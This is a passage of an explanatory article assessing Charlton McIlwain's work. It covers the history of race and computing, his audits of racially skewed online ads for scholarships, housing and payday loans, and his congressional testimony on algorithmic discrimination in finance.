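McIlwain could reply that a failed attempt at control still shows what the people behind it wanted. At the Data & Society event, the host put his question about the company's racial politics to Lepore. She answered that the scientists were among the most progressive in their fields, and that they hoped to prevent violence and amplify the voices of people protesting police brutality. She called the result "super creepy" but largely unintended. Her answer is good evidence of how the scientists saw themselves, but not of what the White House wanted from them, and McIlwain's essay does not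 quote a memo or an order that would settle that. Some people were suspicious at the time. In a 1969 antiwar pamphlet at MIT, critics asked whether such research was for estimating how many riot police were needed to stop a "ghetto rebellion."

### Did it lead to predictive policing?

The link from Simulmatics to predictive policing is weak. Evidence that the company's data, programs or staff ended up in police departments would make it strong, but McIlwain's phrase "this kind of information" leaves open whether any of them did. The dates also weaken the link, because in his Data & Society talk McIlwain put the foundations of predictive policing in the mid-1960s, before the Simulmatics teams went into the cities. Lepore connects the two only through a shared ambition to forecast unrest. This seems right, and it makes Simulmatics more a forerunner of predictive policing than a cause.

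IBM is a better example for McIlwain's argument because the company survived, its customers were police forces, and the systems were actually used. In the same talk, he discussed news reports that the New York City police had secretly shared camera images with IBM for five years to help it build software for searching for suspects by skin color. He said their relationship was really fifty years old. The event's host, Anita Say Chan, a scholar of computing cultures, added that the book describes government agencies working with IBM after the 1965 Watts riots in Los Angeles, and police in Kansas City, Missouri, using early systems of this kind by the 1970s. Still, storing and sharing records is different from predicting crimes, and someone would have to show how one developed into the other.

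McIlwain sometimes goes further and suggests, incorrectly, that controlling Black unrest was the first problem people tried to solve with computers. Lepore points out that UNIVAC was built to count the 1950 census, and McIlwain told Just Tech that officials turned to the "race problem" after computers had already helped with war and space exploration. The more modest claim, that fear of Black protest influenced how American police adopted computers, is much easier to defend.

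### What scholars made of the book

Chan praised *Black Software* for shifting the history of computing from MIT, Stanford and the garages of suburban California to places such as Atlanta, Kansas City, Washington and the historically Black colleges. She said historians usually explained early computing through the Cold War, and McIlwain had shown that unrest at home mattered too. Chan was hosting his talk at an organization he advised, so her praise was not an independent review.

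Mari (2021), reviewing Lepore's book *If Then* in *Technology and Culture*, named McIlwain among the scholars who had already explored the history of Simulmatics.

Chan also admired the book's mixture of interviews, archives and imagined exchanges between historical figures. The imagined exchanges can bring to life people who left few records, but they are the riskiest of the three in a work of history, because readers need to be able to tell which words someone really said. McIlwain acknowledges that he is not a historian and that he left out a great deal, including much of what civil rights leaders had said about technology in the 1960s.

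He says that much of the response has come from Black technologists, who were glad to learn that others had done this before them.

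## What has he done and said about algorithmic discrimination and AI?

McIlwain founded the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies to bring together the few scholars who were asking how technology related to race, and to give them more influence in their own fields and with governments and companies.

McIlwain has given two dates for the Center's founding. He told Congress in 2019 that he founded it in 2017. In his 2023 interview with Just Tech, he said "around 2015 or 2016" and described the Center at that time as a network of people. Both could be right if the network existed for a year or two before it became a formal organization.

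The Center's members are scholars of color, including social scientists, computer scientists, lawyers, artists and journalists. They publish research on how technology affects communities of color and try to get policymakers and the public to use it. By 2023 many similar centers had appeared, and McIlwain was spending much of his time on a larger network to connect them.

He has also studied whose work gets published and cited in his own discipline. For *#CommunicationSoWhite* (2018), Paula Chakravartty, Rachel Kuo, Victoria Grubbs and McIlwain coded the race of lead authors in communication journals from 1990 to 2016, and of the authors cited in those articles. Nonwhite scholars were underrepresented in both groups and in editorial positions. The counts don't show why. Editors and colleagues may overlook these scholars' work, but some of the citation gap could also be because newer scholars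 have had less time to be cited.

### How an ad can reach one race more than another

The Center's largest study of algorithmic discrimination is about online ads, a subject close to McIlwain's work as an expert witness. In *Algorithmic Discrimination*, McIlwain (2023) recalls that the defense in the Emigrant mortgage case asked him what was wrong with targeting, since it is accepted practice in advertising. He answered that targeting is wrong when the product is fundamentally harmful, and discriminatory when the company aims that product only at racially marginalized groups.

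Someone at Emigrant had chosen the newspapers that ran its ads, and so had decided who would see them. Online, an ad can reach mostly one racial group even if the advertiser never selected a race.

This can happen through a proxy such as a zip code, which is a good clue to race because many American neighborhoods are segregated. Google stopped letting housing advertisers target by zip code in 2020, but platforms also offer "lookalike" audiences, made up of people whose online behavior resembles that of a company's existing customers. If those customers are mostly white, the lookalikes probably will be too.

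The platform can also create a racial gap in who sees an ad, even when the advertiser did not want one. Suppose a college asks to reach every adult in New York City but can afford to reach only some of them. The platform auctions each ad space, weighing the college's bid along with factors such as how relevant the ad seems. If the system predicts that people in one neighborhood are less likely to respond, or if other advertisers bid more for them, the college's ad will appear there less often. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann note in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that several studies have found delivery skewed by race or gender for reasons like these.

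A lopsided audience is therefore weak evidence of what the advertiser intended. This is a problem for all three of McIlwain's advertising studies, because they rely on results observed from outside.

### College scholarships in New York

Chang, Bui and McIlwain (2021), in *Targeted Ads and/as Racial Discrimination*, studied which websites compete for the attention of New Yorkers who search for "college scholarships." Ho-Chun Herbert Chang was then at the University of Southern California and Matthew Bui at the University of Michigan. The three researchers used data from Semrush, a marketing company that estimates how visible websites are for a given search and zip code. They collected the top 80 to 120 sites for each search in each zip code.

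They first compared 202 zip codes, counting two as similar if the same sites got about the same traffic in both. For "covid-19" all the zip codes looked identical, but for "college scholarships" they varied.

The researchers then tested whether the variation followed race. For each site, they took the 20 zip codes where it was most visible, added up the white, Black and Asian residents, and compared each group's share with its share of the whole city. Landmark College, the City University of New York (CUNY) and Hope College stood out.

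| Residents of | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark's top 20 zip codes | 71% | 6% | 21% |
| CUNY's top 20 zip codes | 37% | 42% | 19% |
| Hope's top 20 zip codes | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| New York City, as published | 45% | 19% | 12% |
| New York City, counting only these three groups | 59% | 25% | 16% |

The last row recalculates the city's percentages to count only the three groups, as the colleges' percentages seem to do. The published city figures add up to only 76% because the remaining residents are of other races, while each college's figures add up to almost 100%. Chang and colleagues wrote that CUNY reached Black audiences at more than twice the expected rate and that Hope reached Asian audiences at almost three times the expected rate. With the recalculated row, these ratios fall to about 1.7 and a little over 2. The differences are still large, but Hope's white share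 is now below the city's instead of above it.

The percentages also describe who lives in a zip code, although the paper sometimes treats them as if they showed who saw an ad.

More seriously, the study may not have measured ads at all. Semrush tracks both paid ads and ordinary search results, and the paper describes its rankings as positions in Google's search results. The sites most associated with Black or Asian zip codes include the Phoenix Public Library and community colleges in Michigan, which have little reason to advertise in Brooklyn or Queens. The "covid-19" search is also a weak comparison, because the paper's table lists its advertising price as zero.

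If these are mostly unpaid results, the study may still have found that New Yorkers see different colleges depending on where they live, but it would be weak evidence of whom the colleges were trying to reach. Some of the pattern could also be noise. The researchers highlighted the colleges with the most lopsided results out of many sites and did not test whether chance could explain them. They acknowledged that income might explain some of the differences and planned to test this later.

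In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), researchers separated the platform's role from the advertiser's by buying ads for real schools on Meta's platform and comparing who received them. They found racial discrimination in Meta's delivery. This is much better evidence than the New York study that education ads can discriminate, because the researchers were the advertisers and knew what they had asked for.

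### Jobs and houses in Los Angeles

The project's 2022 report, Bui, Chang and McIlwain's *Targeted Ads*, added searches for jobs and houses in Los Angeles. The team also collected about 22 million text ads to study their content as well as where they appeared.

In the job search, the staffing company Manpower was most visible in zip codes where 82% of residents were white. A small roofing company was among the top sites for Black neighborhoods. In the housing search, Auction.com, which sells foreclosed homes, was among the top five sites for Black neighborhoods. The most common words in ads for white neighborhoods were about design, location and luxury, while the most common words in ads for Black neighborhoods were about foreclosure.

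If this is right, people who type the same words into Google get different ideas of what they could have. But the evidence is poor. The researchers had limited the ads for Black neighborhoods to those about auctions, so those ads were bound to mention foreclosure. The charts also show Los Angeles with the same racial makeup as New York, including a Black share of 19%, about twice Los Angeles's actual share.

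The top job site for Black neighborhoods has an Italian web address that translates as "curtains, fabrics and furnishings in Viterbo", a town near Rome. Bui and colleagues attributed this to local employers advertising in a Little Italy. A spam site or a data error seems much more likely.

The three researchers called these results preliminary. They put more weight on the idea of algorithmic discrimination, which they offered as an alternative to "algorithmic fairness." Researchers in that field often define fairness with a formula. Under demographic parity, for example, an ad system must show an ad to equal proportions of Black and white users. Bui and colleagues think this approach treats discrimination as an error in a single system and misses how advertising companies, data brokers and platforms together build on older forms of segregation.

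### Payday loans

McIlwain developed this argument in his 2023 report on payday loans, small, expensive loans that borrowers are supposed to repay quickly. PolicyLink, a research and advocacy institute for racial equity, commissioned the report alongside one by the computer scientist Danaë Metaxa, according to PolicyLink's *Digital advertising*.

He ran two audits. For the first, he chose 57 search phrases, such as "payday loans near me" and "i need money now," and used Semrush to find which sites were advertising for them in ten heavily Black zip codes and ten almost entirely white ones. This time he specified display ads, which avoids the main doubt about the New York study. He got results for 1,142 sites.

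McIlwain treated three things as signs that a site intended to target: how many advertising and tracking tools it had, whether it advertised only in Black or only in white zip codes, and how many of the phrases it competed for. Advertisers competed for an average of four phrases in the Black zip codes and three in the white ones, a statistically significant difference.

He then used two marketing scores, which rate a website largely by the other sites that link to it, to estimate how reputable the advertisers were. Sites that advertised only in Black zip codes averaged 26 and 35 on the two scores, compared with 38 and 45 for sites that advertised only in white zip codes. McIlwain concluded that Black users were disproportionately exposed to sites that were more likely to be predatory.

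The Black zip codes averaged about 21,500 residents and included suburbs of Washington and Detroit, while the white ones averaged about 4,000 and were mostly small towns, so lenders might advertise differently in them for reasons other than race. McIlwain's counts are also inconsistent. He lists 45 sites that advertised only in Black zip codes and 76 only in white ones, but his table of scores has 83 and 144.

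The scores also do not measure how bad a loan is. McIlwain pointed to CashNetUSA, a high-interest lender, on the Black list and to Chase and Capital One on the white list. But the Black list also includes Eastern Bank and several credit unions, and the white list includes the payday lender Check Into Cash. Checking the interest rates and fees on each site would have been a better test.

His second audit covered 15 neighboring, majority-Black zip codes in Philadelphia. He combined online ads and search results with businesses he found on Google Maps, and drew a network of 3,380 points and 32,808 connections. It was meant to show what a resident short of cash encounters on the street and on a phone. Ace Cash Express, for example, had two websites and offices in all 15 zip codes.

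This is a good way to think about the problem, since someone who walks past a lender every day may be more likely to click on its ad. But McIlwain also reported that payday lenders and similar businesses made up more than a third of the establishments in the area, five times the number of grocery stores. He found the establishments by searching Google Maps for "payday loan" and each zip code. That search would find lenders and miss most grocery stores, so the comparison is meaningless.

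McIlwain deliberately left out a white comparison area. He argued that in many respects no white neighborhood is comparable, because none has the same history of discrimination. He also pointed out that a lender could meet a simple standard of fairness by advertising terrible loans equally to everyone. He is right that this would not be a good outcome, but a study of Black neighborhoods alone can support only a claim of harm, not one of discrimination.

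McIlwain acknowledges that researchers usually cannot get data on who saw an ad, whether they took out a loan, and what happened to them afterwards. He therefore wants regulators to require any company that targets protected groups with suspected predatory products to disclose the resulting loans and their terms. He also proposes requiring lenders with bad records to get permission before advertising in vulnerable areas. He modeled this rule on the Voting Rights Act, which once required some places to get federal approval before changing their election rules.

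Under McIlwain's proposals, platforms would have to test whether lookalike audiences overlap with racial groups, and could ban predatory lenders, rank them lower or charge them more. He also suggests that governments or nonprofits offer cheap short-term loans. The loans seem like his most important proposal, because people who search for "i need money now" will still need money if the ads disappear.

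### His testimony to Congress

On December 6, 2019, McIlwain testified to the House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence about automation in finance, using a mortgage application as an example. An app might collect the applicant's details and credit report, then send both to a loan officer. A bank could go further and use an algorithm to predict the risk of default from the applicant's credit score, income and debts, and then approve or reject the loan. A second algorithm might set the interest rate to maximize the bank's profit.

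The example usefully separates approval from price, since a bank could approve equal shares of Black and white applicants and still charge the Black applicants more.

Most of his testimony was about jobs. He said that African Americans, Hispanics and Asians together made up only 22% of the financial workforce, and that fewer than 3.5% of financial planners were Black or Latino. He expected automation to eliminate many jobs and thought underrepresented groups would be most at risk. They were also underrepresented in the technology industry, where some of the new jobs would be.

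A group's risk depends on which jobs its members hold, however, and underrepresentation alone does not raise it. The task force's chairman, Bill Foster, cited a forecast of 200,000 job cuts in American banking over ten years, which he said would certainly affect back offices, call centers and customer service. If Black and Latino employees are concentrated in these jobs, McIlwain's fear is reasonable, but he gave no figures on this.

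Another witness, the investment researcher Marcos Lopez de Prado, was more hopeful, telling the task force that wage gaps between ethnic groups should narrow as technical skill comes to matter more than connections, according to the House Financial Services Committee's hearing record. One possible difficulty with this prediction is that Black workers held only 4% of technology jobs, according to McIlwain.

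McIlwain took his answer from Bayard Rustin, the civil rights leader, who had written about automation in the 1960s. Rustin thought that Black workers' only hope was for the country to plan deliberately for the loss of their jobs. McIlwain quoted his view that "the chief problem is not automation, but social injustice itself," and asked for the same kind of planning in finance, including specific goals for retraining workers.

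### Are technical fixes enough?

McIlwain's best-known claim about AI is that technical fixes cannot fully solve algorithmic discrimination, though he does not oppose them. In the testimony quoted above, he called for algorithms that outsiders can audit and described a Michigan system that falsely accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud without human review. Better data and a person checking the results would have prevented much of that harm.

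He argues that discrimination can persist despite such improvements. He wanted developers to find out how their systems affect each racial group, instead of ignoring race and hoping the systems would be fair. In the Just Tech interview, he said that people expect to solve the problem by adjusting code because they have long thought of technology and race as separate.

As evidence, McIlwain cited a 2019 working paper on mortgages by Robert Bartlett and three colleagues. He said that algorithmic lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders but still charged Black and Latino borrowers more. He presented the higher prices as a separate finding, but the 40% figure also referred to prices. The paper found that online lenders did not discriminate in approvals, and that the extra interest they charged minority borrowers was 40% smaller than what face-to-face lenders charged.

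The version that Bartlett and colleagues published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022 is less favorable to algorithms. For loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, the racial gap in interest rates was about the same at online lenders as at others, but for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, it was smaller at online lenders. The 40% figure is therefore no longer the study's general result.

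Supporters of technical fixes can point to the study's results for federally insured loans, where borrowers seem to have paid a smaller penalty when they dealt with an algorithm. McIlwain can reply that the gap did not disappear, and that automation hardly helped with the other loans. The study is limited as evidence for either side because people choose their lenders, and those who borrow online may differ from those who don't.

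McIlwain drew a stronger conclusion, that racial discrimination persists even with a "fair, accurate, and transparent" algorithm. The study does not show this, because a system that charges Black borrowers more than white borrowers with the same credit risk is not fair. A lender could change how it sets prices, but it has little reason to because the higher prices are profitable. This supports his broader view, since someone has to make lenders want the technical fix.

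### Recent statements

On October 29, 2025, McIlwain spoke at the New York Public Library with the journalist Julia Angwin and Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity. Janet Haven of Data & Society hosted the discussion about how to make AI accountable and use it in the public interest. The organizers' announcement, the Social Science Research Council's *Understanding AI with Data & Society* (2025), criticizes the technology industry's concentrated power and lack of regulation, but that framing is the organizers', not McIlwain's. Data & Society's *Understanding AI* (2025) provides a full video.

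His latest academic work on the subject is *Algorithmic discrimination* (2026), by Bui, McIlwain, Chang and Seyi Olojo. They argue that targeted ads are "designed to discriminate" because they use past racial patterns to determine which communities see an opportunity. They also want researchers to start from the everyday experiences of the people affected.

This goes further than what McIlwain told the court in the Emigrant case, where the harm depended on what the bank was selling. "Discriminate" can mean telling people apart, which all targeted advertising does, or treating a group unfairly. Showing unfair treatment requires evidence about who lost what, which his studies of search data could not provide.

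None of these works contains a statement by McIlwain on catastrophic risk from AI.
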